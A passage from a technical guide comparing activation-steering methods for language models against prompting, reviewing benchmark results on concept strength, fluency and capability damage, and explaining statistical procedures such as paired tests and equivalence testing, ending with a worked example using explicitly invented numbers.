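The result clearly doesn't depend on equal weights. It is less certain for a reader who cares about only one or two kinds of damage, because some other method beat the prompt in 8% to 11% of the draws with concentrated weights. The individual measures would be more useful to that reader. The test also treats each measured average as exact and uses the same eleven measures throughout, including the safety scores that broken text can improve.

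### English results at the selected strengths

For its multilingual tests, SteerScope fixes each method at the strength with the highest average AxBench score. The English part uses 50 concepts and 20 instructions per concept, which gives 1,000 answers per method. The tables below show changes from the unsteered model, in points on scales from 0 to 2. S-PSR is the single-layer version of PSR, and the random direction is a mean difference computed after shuffling the labels.

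**Gemma 2 9B**

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.180 |
| Prompting | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.028 |
| Prompting, fixed wording | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 | 0.985 |
| S-PSR | 1.223 | 0.326 | 0.142 | 0.935 |
| HyperSteer | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 | 0.913 |
| FLAS | 1.150 | 0.412 | 0.183 | 0.854 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 | 0.576 |
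| Mean-difference addition | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 | 0.346 |
| ODESteer | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.180 | 0.037 |
| Random direction | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.022 |

**Gemma 2 2B**

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 |
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
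| FLAS | 1.061 | 0.671 | 0.146 | 0.615 |
| Prompting, fixed wording | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.601 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 | 0.343 | 0.156 | 0.584 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 0.449 |
| S-PSR | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.377 | 0.321 |
| Mean-difference addition | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.219 |
| Spherical Steering | 0.083 | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.054 |
| ODESteer | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.031 |
| Random direction | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.004 | −0.006 |

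A-PSR has the highest overall gain on both models. Its answers are less relevant and less fluent than those from prompting, but it expresses the concept more strongly, which outweighs both losses in the AxBench score. Prompting is therefore the better choice for minimizing damage, though A-PSR might suit someone who needs the concept to be unmistakable. On the larger model, the fixed prompt is worth trying first even for that purpose, because it produced the highest concept gain of all. It tells the model to include the concept even where it makes no sense.

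Learned vectors did much better than the mean difference at the same layer. With HyperSteer, the larger model expressed the concept 2.7 times as strongly as with mean-difference addition, with a smaller fluency loss and a slightly larger relevance loss. S-PSR strengthened the concept nearly as much, with less relevance loss than mean-difference addition and almost the same fluency loss. HyperSteer also steers by adding a vector, so addition can't be the main reason the mean difference did poorly. On the smaller model, HyperSteer kept its advantage, but S-PSR did more damage than mean-difference addition while having a stronger effect.

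HyperSteer and PSR receive a description of the concept or a prompt, whereas addition derives the concept from examples. This extra information can't explain every gain, because RePS learns from the examples alone and still raised the concept score by 1.387 on the larger model, though its relevance score fell by 0.663. Training doesn't guarantee a good vector, since the trained linear probe raised the concept score by only 0.234 on that model.

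The second experiment roughly reproduces the AxBench results. In AxBench, addition at layer 20 scored 0.178 on the smaller model and 0.322 on the larger one, close to the gains of 0.219 and 0.346 in the second experiment. Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept using separate instructions, while Yang and colleagues chose one strength for all concepts using the same data on which they report results. The agreement therefore suggests that addition's low score isn't due to how the strength was chosen.

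### Why Spherical Steering looks gentle

Spherical Steering is the only rotation method in SteerScope. On the larger model it did far less damage than addition, but it hardly steered. Its concept gain of 0.031 is slightly below that of the random direction, a difference of three points over 1,000 answers, and the random direction damaged fluency less. On the smaller model, Spherical Steering achieved only about a quarter of addition's concept gain but caused 87% as much fluency loss.

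More strength wouldn't have helped. Yang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 1, and the best average scores came at 0.4 and 0.6. But they kept the two settings of the gate fixed, with $\kappa = 20$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for every concept. At those values, the gate opens only if the cosine $c$ between the activation and the steering direction satisfies

$$\tanh(-20c) > 0.1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c < -0.005$$

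A lower $\beta$ opens the gate more easily. At $\beta = -0.15$, for example, the limit would be about 0.008. The next table shows both values of $\beta$ applied to four activations, with $\alpha = 0.4$.

| Cosine before steering | After steering, $\beta = 0.1$ | After steering, $\beta = -0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

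The two values of $\beta$ give similar results except close to zero, so choosing 0.1 over −0.15 probably isn't the main problem. A more serious problem is that the gate measures from zero rather than from the average cosine of ordinary text. Suppose the cosines of ordinary tokens average 0.03 for some concept, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Only 4% of the tokens would fall below −0.005, and the method would leave the rest unchanged at any strength. If the average were −0.03, 89% would fall below that limit. A concept could therefore get almost no steering because of an offset unrelated to whether the text contains it.

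Setting $\beta$ close to −1 would keep the gate open for nearly every token, so tuning $\beta$ for each concept might improve the result a great deal. This explanation fits the weak effect but is untested, because SteerScope doesn't measure how often the gate opened or test the rotation without it.

The choice of layer is a less likely cause of Spherical Steering's weak effect. Layer 20 is proportionally much deeper in the smaller model than in the larger one, yet the method was weak in both, and addition had a clear effect at the same layer. Spherical Steering may still need more layers than addition does, since You and colleagues designed it for a selected set of layers, each with its own direction, and SteerScope used only one.

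The task probably matters more. You et al. worked with truthfulness, where a false answer is the opposite of a true one, and the gate detects activations that lean toward the opposite. A concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge has no opposite. An answer about cooking merely lacks the concept, so its activations may not point away from the steering direction.

ODESteer's results suggest that the gate isn't the only possible obstacle on this task. The method fits a nonlinear boundary between texts with and without the concept, then moves the activation by following a differential equation for a time equal to the strength (*Steering Geometry*). It has no such gate, yet on the larger model it gained a tenth as much as addition and lost more fluency.

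SteerScope therefore does not support the claim that Spherical Steering damages output less than addition does, but it is weak evidence against rotation in general because it tests only one gated rotation, at one pair of gate settings, on a task for which the gate seems poorly suited.

### Damage in other languages and with fewer examples

A method can damage output more in other languages than in English. Yang and colleagues reused the directions and strengths from English with the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, addition expressed the concept as strongly as before, but its relevance loss rose from 0.265 to 0.606 and its fluency loss from 0.260 to 0.578. With prompting, relevance loss rose only from 0.111 to 0.197, and fluency hardly changed. Addition also did more damage in the other languages on the larger model, but fluency loss rose much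 less, from 0.138 to 0.202.

These figures compare each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so they don't simply reflect the model's weaker Korean or Italian. Of the 13 methods with a substantial effect on the smaller model, 11 reduced relevance more outside English than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more.

Addition may also need more than a handful of examples on a small model. In a test with 24 training texts per concept, its overall gain was 0.027 on the 2B model and 0.209 on the 9B model. The models always chose the most probable next token in this test, whereas they sampled randomly for the English results above, so the low figure for the 2B model could come from the smaller training set, the different way of choosing tokens, or both.

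### What SteerScope leaves untested

Of the 23 methods SteerScope compares, the only alternatives that are supposed to do less damage than addition are one kind of rotation and several learned edits. None of the 23 is an affine map, a transport map or a capping rule. The paper's catalogue of steering methods includes COBRAS, Angular Steering and Selective Steering, but the paper doesn't test them.

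Both models belong to the same family, so the ranking may not carry over to others. Using layer 20 probably also puts addition at a disadvantage on the smaller model. In AxBench, addition scored 0.297 at layer 10 of that model but only 0.178 at layer 20. ReFT-r1 also did better at layer 10, but prompting doesn't require choosing a layer and A-PSR edits every layer, so the choice of layer could explain part of the gap between them and single-layer addition.

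The judged answers are limited to 128 tokens, which is too short to show a slow decline in quality. The mathematics and formatting tests allow up to 1,024 tokens and would show some failures that appear later, but they use only 50 of the concepts, and the mathematics problems come from the easiest level of their collection.

### Simple vectors in FaithSteer-BENCH

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering remains reliable at one fixed strength. It compares four ways of finding a vector, adding each vector at one layer. For each method, it uses the strength that gives the wanted answer the highest probability on separate calibration questions. It checks whether the method controls the behavior, preserves general ability and still works when the prompt changes.

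Their results for refusal include a useful comparison between mean-difference addition and ITI, whose vector comes from a classifier. On Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two methods gave the wanted answer nearly the same average probability:

| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
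| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Mean-difference addition passed the general-ability check on all three models, and ITI failed it on all three. Because both methods add a vector and had about the same effect, the difference probably comes from the vector's direction. Ding and colleagues suggest that ITI's direction overlaps more with directions the model uses for other tasks. Two vectors based on principal components caused larger and more consistent losses in general ability than mean-difference addition did.

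Neither mean-difference addition nor ITI passed the check on control, which requires a high level of the behavior, a clear improvement over the unsteered model and stable results across questions. All the tests use multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure whether the models could still write fluently.

The tests with changed prompts are harder to interpret. When Ding and colleagues encoded the questions in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, the probability of the wanted answer under mean-difference addition fell from 0.77 to 0.51 on Llama 2 7B. They treat this as a failure of steering, but a model that can't read Base64 would have to guess with or without steering. Their measure divides the steered result on the encoded question by the steered result on the plain one, without subtracting any loss in the unsteered model.

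### Harmful and beneficial side effects

Some side effects are improvements, and averaging them with the harmful ones can hide how large the harm is. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It steers a model on one aspect of safety and measures the effect on others. Of 990 such measurements with five methods and three models, 515 showed a harmful change, 343 showed a beneficial one and 132 showed no change.

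Just over half of the changes were harmful, but they made up 84.3% of the total when the researchers squared each change to give large ones more weight. This implies that a typical harmful change was nearly twice as large as a typical beneficial one. SteerScope's average doesn't square the changes, so two methods with the same composite score could differ in how much serious harm they do.

The 84.3% figure pools all five methods. It shows that large side effects of steering tend to be harmful, but it can't be used to rank simple methods against complex ones.

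### Where prompting loses its lead

In *Steerable by Design* (2026), the comparison again favors prompting over mean-difference addition. On a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, addition scored 1.11 for concept but only 0.15 for relevance and 0.03 for fluency. Three prompting results in the same table range from 0.45 to 1.21 for concept, with at least 1.85 for relevance and 1.22 for fluency. However, the paper reports each adjustable method at the strength with the highest concept score, regardless of the effect on the text. At that strength, addition has almost destroyed the answer, so its scores are weak evidence of the damage at a strength anyone would use.

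That paper's main experiment instead builds control into the model during pretraining. The resulting model, Mancelle-3B, scored 1.31 for concept, 1.79 for relevance and 0.97 for fluency. This is far better than addition on Pythia, but the two results come from different models, and the method requires training a model from scratch.

Prompting doesn't always beat steering. You et al. tested a prompt with five worked examples on TruthfulQA. On Qwen2.5 7B, its combined score for true and informative answers was 76.9, about nine points above addition and just below Spherical Steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of prompt scored only 38.9, at least nine points below both addition and the unsteered model. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that combining prompting with steering made models follow instructions more accurately than prompting alone, although some models became less coherent.

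*PosteriorBench* (2026) uses a stricter standard for side effects. A model may show a rare behavior on its own once in a thousand answers, and those answers indicate how it writes when only that behavior is present. The benchmark uses KL divergence to measure how far a control method's output departs from the distribution of these natural answers, and lower is better.

Which method came closer depended on the behavior. When the goal was to include Chinese characters, steering had a lower divergence than a plain instruction on all three models tested:

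| Model | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 11.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.8 | 28.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.5 | 88.2 |

For contrastive phrasing, the instruction came closer on both Qwen models. These figures come from a single prompt shared by all three models, so the sample is small. A broader test on the smallest model gave a similar split. Steering always produced em dashes, profanity, repeated words and Chinese characters often enough to pass, and it always failed on contrastive phrasing and on mentions of ChatGPT or goblins. Behaviors that show up in single tokens may be easier to steer than those that depend on sentence structure, but that wouldn't explain the failures on mentions of ChatGPT or goblins.

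## Running the comparison on your own model

The published comparisons give different winners on different models and behaviors, so anyone choosing a method will probably have to run a small comparison, in roughly this order:

1. Write down the behavior, the level of it that is needed and the damage that is acceptable.
2. Measure the unsteered model, and a prompt that asks for the behavior.
3. Tune plain addition, first the layer and then the strength.
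4. Add one alternative that uses the same direction at the same layer.
5. Run both methods over a range of strengths and compare their damage at equal behavior.
6. Freeze one strength per method and test it on new questions.

### Fixing the behavior and the limit

The behavior test should include cases where the behavior would be wrong. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used mean-difference addition to make two models less sycophantic. They turned each of 64 facts into two prompts, one from a user who has the fact wrong and one from a user who has it right, and scored each model in two ways. Steering improved the score with mistaken users in all four results, but in three it also lowered the score with users who were right. The steering seems to have made the models contradict people in general, which would have looked like a success if the test had included only mistaken users.

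The damage measures also need to be chosen with care. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes damage to fluency and unrelated abilities from unwanted changes in behaviors close to the target. An example of the second kind would be a model that is steered to refuse harmful requests and also starts refusing harmless ones.

Some damage tests may not respond to steering, so each one is worth checking. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength when they steered only the last token position, because the model answers each question in one pass and so receives only one edit. When they steered all positions, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They switched to mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. A simple check is to run vector addition once at a strength that visibly ruins the text,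 then drop any damage test whose score doesn't change.

### Measuring the unsteered model and a prompt

The unsteered baseline needs to be the model in the form people will use. Bhandari and Wade compressed Mistral 7B to four bits per weight, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.5% to 36.5% without any steering. If they had compared a steered compressed model with the original, they would have wrongly attributed those 18 points to steering.

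Running the unsteered model twice with different random seeds shows how large a difference chance alone produces. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar comparison of a model with itself in its method. If two steering methods differ by no more than the two unsteered runs do, chance alone could explain the difference.

The next step is to test a prompt, because the SteerScope results suggest that a prompt may make further comparisons unnecessary. If a prompt reaches the required level within the limit, steering is worth using only if it offers another advantage, such as finer control of strength.

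### Tuning addition under a capability limit

Raj's procedure is worth copying for this step. He split the examples of each behavior into three sets. For sycophancy, he used 900 pairs to build the vector and 300 to choose the settings, and held out 300 for the final test.

To choose the layer, Raj added the vector at strengths 1 and −1 at every layer and found where the two results differed most. He then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and at the four layers on either side. He kept the layer where the best results in each direction gave the largest combined gain.

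Only then did he look at capability. For each strength $\alpha$ at the chosen layer, he measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, using about 1,500 questions from each. Write $L_k(\alpha)$ for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change on test $k$. A strength is allowed under a limit $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

and the rule picks the allowed strength that changes the behavior most. Zero is one of the candidates, so the rule can also conclude that no useful strength is safe enough.

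Using the lower end of the interval makes the rule strict. Suppose an edit turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but with 1,500 questions the interval extends one point below zero, which is at the edge of a 1-point limit. This may be one reason Raj's rule gave zero in 32 of 56 cases with a 1-point limit but in only one case with a 3-point limit.

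Many of the chosen settings failed on new questions, usually because they failed the capability test. Under the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings changed the behavior in the intended direction. Loosening the limit from 3 to 5 points raised the share that passed on both behavior and capability only from 73% to 77%. For tests of this size, 3 points is a reasonable starting limit.

Two details of the procedure could put addition at a disadvantage in the comparison. Raj chose the layer by its effect on behavior alone, and a neighboring layer might steer slightly less but do much less damage. He also tested strengths half a unit apart, which is coarse near the limit. Repeating the sweep at two or three nearby layers, with smaller steps, would address both.

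The range of strengths also has to suit the norm of the model's activations. Bhandari and Wade found an average norm of 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and 403 in Gemma 2 9B at the layers they steered.

### Checking the direction

Before adding a second method, it helps to check that the vector itself changes the behavior. Raj tested this at 109 settings by comparing the real vector with three kinds of substitute, 20 of each per setting. The first were random directions with the same length as the real vector. The second were mean differences recomputed after swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs. The third were the random directions described earlier, which had the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the real vector. The real vectors changed the behavior score by 0.124 on average.

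| Substitute | Average change in behavior | Settings where the real vector clearly beat the substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, same shift on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 84% |

"Clearly" here means above the 97.5th percentile of the 20 substitutes, which is a rough standard with so few.

The shuffled directions had almost no effect on average, yet at over a quarter of the settings the real vector didn't clearly beat them. Work by Luo and colleagues suggests this is because swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its difference. If most differences share a large component, their sum after shuffling still tends to point along the real vector or directly against it. These opposite effects cancel on average, but individual shuffled directions can still have large effects.

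With 320 shuffles of an anti-sycophancy vector on Qwen3 14B, a quarter of the results had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four steered more strongly than the real vector did, and all four had cosines above 0.8. Failing to beat shuffled labels therefore doesn't prove that a vector is meaningless. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines as well, and they give a quick estimate of their spread:

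$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i \cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2}}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the real direction scaled to length 1. For this vector the estimate was 0.61 and the measured spread 0.58. Collecting more pairs doesn't automatically reduce it, because the number of pairs cancels.

The same experiment gives a reason to use exactly the same direction for both methods. At an equal shift on unrelated prompts, directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real vector still produced 73% of its effect. Two quite different directions can therefore score similarly on the behavior, and nothing guarantees that they do similar damage. (The result covers one behavior at one layer of one model.)

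### Sweeping both methods

The alternative should edit the same token positions as addition and get the same number of tuning runs. If the alternative has a gate, a third run that uses addition with the same gate will show how much of any gain comes from the gate.

Each sweep should run from no visible effect to broken text, but the level at which the methods are compared should be set without the strengths that break the text. Bhandari and Wade steered models toward shorter reasoning, which shrank by 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the models abruptly began to return empty answers. Their original rule set the comparison level at a fraction of the greatest effect, which occurred when the answers were empty. They corrected the rule by first excluding every strength at which more than 10% of answers failed.

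Two sweeps rarely produce the same behavior scores, so you have to interpolate one of the curves. Makarov ran addition at extra strengths, up to 6, until its curve covered every toxicity level the clustered maps had reached. He then interpolated addition's perplexity at each map's toxicity. To estimate the uncertainty, he redrew the prompts at random 2,000 times and repeated the whole calculation each time, which is safer than treating the interpolated value as exact.

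### How many questions the test needs

Suppose a steered model answers 60% of 300 questions correctly. The standard error of that score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/300}$, or 2.8 points. If a second method has the same accuracy on a different 300 questions, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 4 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 8 points, so this test can't distinguish a harmless method from one that lowers accuracy by 5 points.

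Giving both methods the same questions helps a great deal, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. Questions that both methods get right, or both get wrong, then add nothing to the difference. Let $b$ be the share that only the first method answers correctly and $c$ the share that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is $b - c$, with standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

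If the two methods disagree on 10% of 300 questions, with one right and the other wrong, and their overall accuracy is the same, the 95% margin of error on the difference is $1.96\sqrt{0.1/300}$, or about 3.6 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,800 questions. A pilot with 200 questions will give a rough disagreement rate for choosing the sample size. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it requires nothing extra.

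These formulas assume independent questions, so 300 questions reworded four ways should not be counted as 1,200. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and found that the correct value was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups, such as a passage with all its questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this and calculates how many questions a test needs.

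If the model samples its answers at random, asking each question several times reduces the noise further. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behavior.

Even a perfect confidence interval over questions leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of examples used to build the vector. Bhandari and Wade drew new pairs, prompts and questions five times and rebuilt the vector each time. Repeating the fit this way shows whether a method's lead comes from the method itself or from one lucky vector.

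### Showing that two methods are equivalent

Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two methods do equal damage, because a small test almost always gives that result. If the estimated difference is 2 points and the margin of error is 8, the true difference could be anywhere from 6 points in favor of one method to 10 in favor of the other.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the methods differ by a meaningful amount, and the data must show that they don't. Before the test, the researcher sets a margin, say 2 points, below which a difference would be too small to affect the choice of method. The methods count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the first method is worse by 2 points or more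 and one to rule out the same for the second. Makarov used equivalence tests to compare clustered transport with addition.

Bhandari and Wade compared the capability loss from steering in compressed and uncompressed models at equal behavior. For eight-bit compression, the difference was −1.0 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +0.7, which they classified as equivalent under their rule. For four-bit compression, it was −1.7 points, with an interval from −6.7 to +3.3, which they classified as inconclusive. The two estimates are close, but only the eight-bit one is precise enough to support a claim of equivalence.

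A difference can also be real but too small to matter. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from 0.2 to 1.4 shows that one method does less damage, but by less than the margin.

Proving equivalence takes more questions than the calculation above suggests. With 3,800 questions and 10% disagreement, the 90% interval extends 0.84 points on either side of the estimate. The interval fits inside a 1-point margin only if the estimate is within 0.16 points of zero, which happens about a quarter of the time even if the methods are equal. The next table shows how many questions give an 80% chance of proving equivalence when the methods are equal.

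| Disagreement between the methods | Margin of 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,300 | 1,100 | 480 | 170 |
| 10% | 8,600 | 2,100 | 950 | 340 |
| 20% | 17,100 | 4,300 | 1,900 | 690 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at 10% disagreement it can support a margin of about 2.5 points and no less.

When you run several tests, whether to correct the significance levels depends on your claim. If you claim that the methods are equivalent on every measure, every test must pass, so no correction is necessary. If a win on any one of ten measures would count, chance alone will often produce one, so you need a correction such as Holm's, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

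### Signs of a false win

A new method that barely steers will appear to do little damage on every measure. You can check for this by testing whether it changes the behavior more than a random direction does. Spherical Steering failed this test on the larger model in SteerScope. Yang and colleagues left a method out of their trade-off plots if its concept score never reached 0.2 out of 2.

A related problem is an untuned baseline. If a comparison reports one strength for addition without explaining the choice, or takes it from a paper on another model, the damage may come from steering too strongly. A sweep that includes weaker settings would show whether this is the cause.

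The advantage may also disappear when both methods produce the same amount of the behavior. Matching them this way can instead reveal an advantage, as a comparison at equal strength would not have shown that Makarov's selective map is better on fluency.

Weak steering sometimes improves scores on unrelated tests, which can make a method appear to improve the model instead of damaging it. Yang and colleagues found that reversing the steering direction removed or reversed such gains. They take this to mean that the steered concept overlaps with what the test measures, so the gain is weak evidence that the edit does little damage.

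Finally, a gain that only one judge detects may be due to the judge rather than the steering method. Luo and colleagues had three people rate answers from steered and unsteered models, and the raters agreed almost perfectly. The automatic judge, Gemma 3 27B, agreed with them much less. Its score was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.80 that the researchers had required in advance. Two people can rate a hundred answers from each method in about a day, without knowing which method produced them, and this would catch an error of that size.

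### A worked decision with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. A team wants a model to show a certain behavior in at least 70% of its answers. It will accept a loss of up to 5 points on a set of general questions, and it considers differences of less than 2 points between methods unimportant. Without steering, the model shows the behavior in 20% of answers. A prompt raises that to 58%, still below the target, with a loss of 0.4 points. The team then tests addition and capping over a range of settings, using the same direction and layer for both.

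| Setting, weak to strong | Addition: behavior | Addition: points lost | Capping: behavior | Capping: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.3 | 33% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 52% | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 66% | 2.4 | 64% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 76% | 5.0 | 74% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 84% | 12.0 | 86% | 8.0 |

At the same behavior level, 74%, addition loses about 4.5 points and capping loses 3.2. Comparing addition at setting 5 with capping at setting 4 would give losses of 12.0 and 3.2 points, which makes addition look almost four times as damaging, but most of that gap comes from the choice of settings.

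The team estimates by interpolation that addition loses 3.4 points and capping loses 2.7 at the required 70%. It then fixes each method at the strength that should reach 70% and runs both on 1,000 new prompts and 3,200 new questions. Addition shows the behavior in 70% of answers and capping in 71%. The 90% interval for the difference is −0.8 to 2.8 points, which is within the 3-point margin the team had set for behavior.

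On the new questions, addition loses 3.5 points and capping loses 2.9. The methods disagree on 10% of the questions, so the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 1.5 points, inside the 2-point margin. The 95% interval for addition's own loss runs from 2.3 to 4.7 points, within the 5-point limit. The team can treat the two methods as equivalent for this purpose and keep addition, which it already has running.

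With a stricter target of 80%, addition would lose about 8.5 points and capping about 5.6, so neither would meet the limit. If the team could accept a loss of 7 points, capping would be the only candidate, and they would need to confirm its result on new questions before relying on it.
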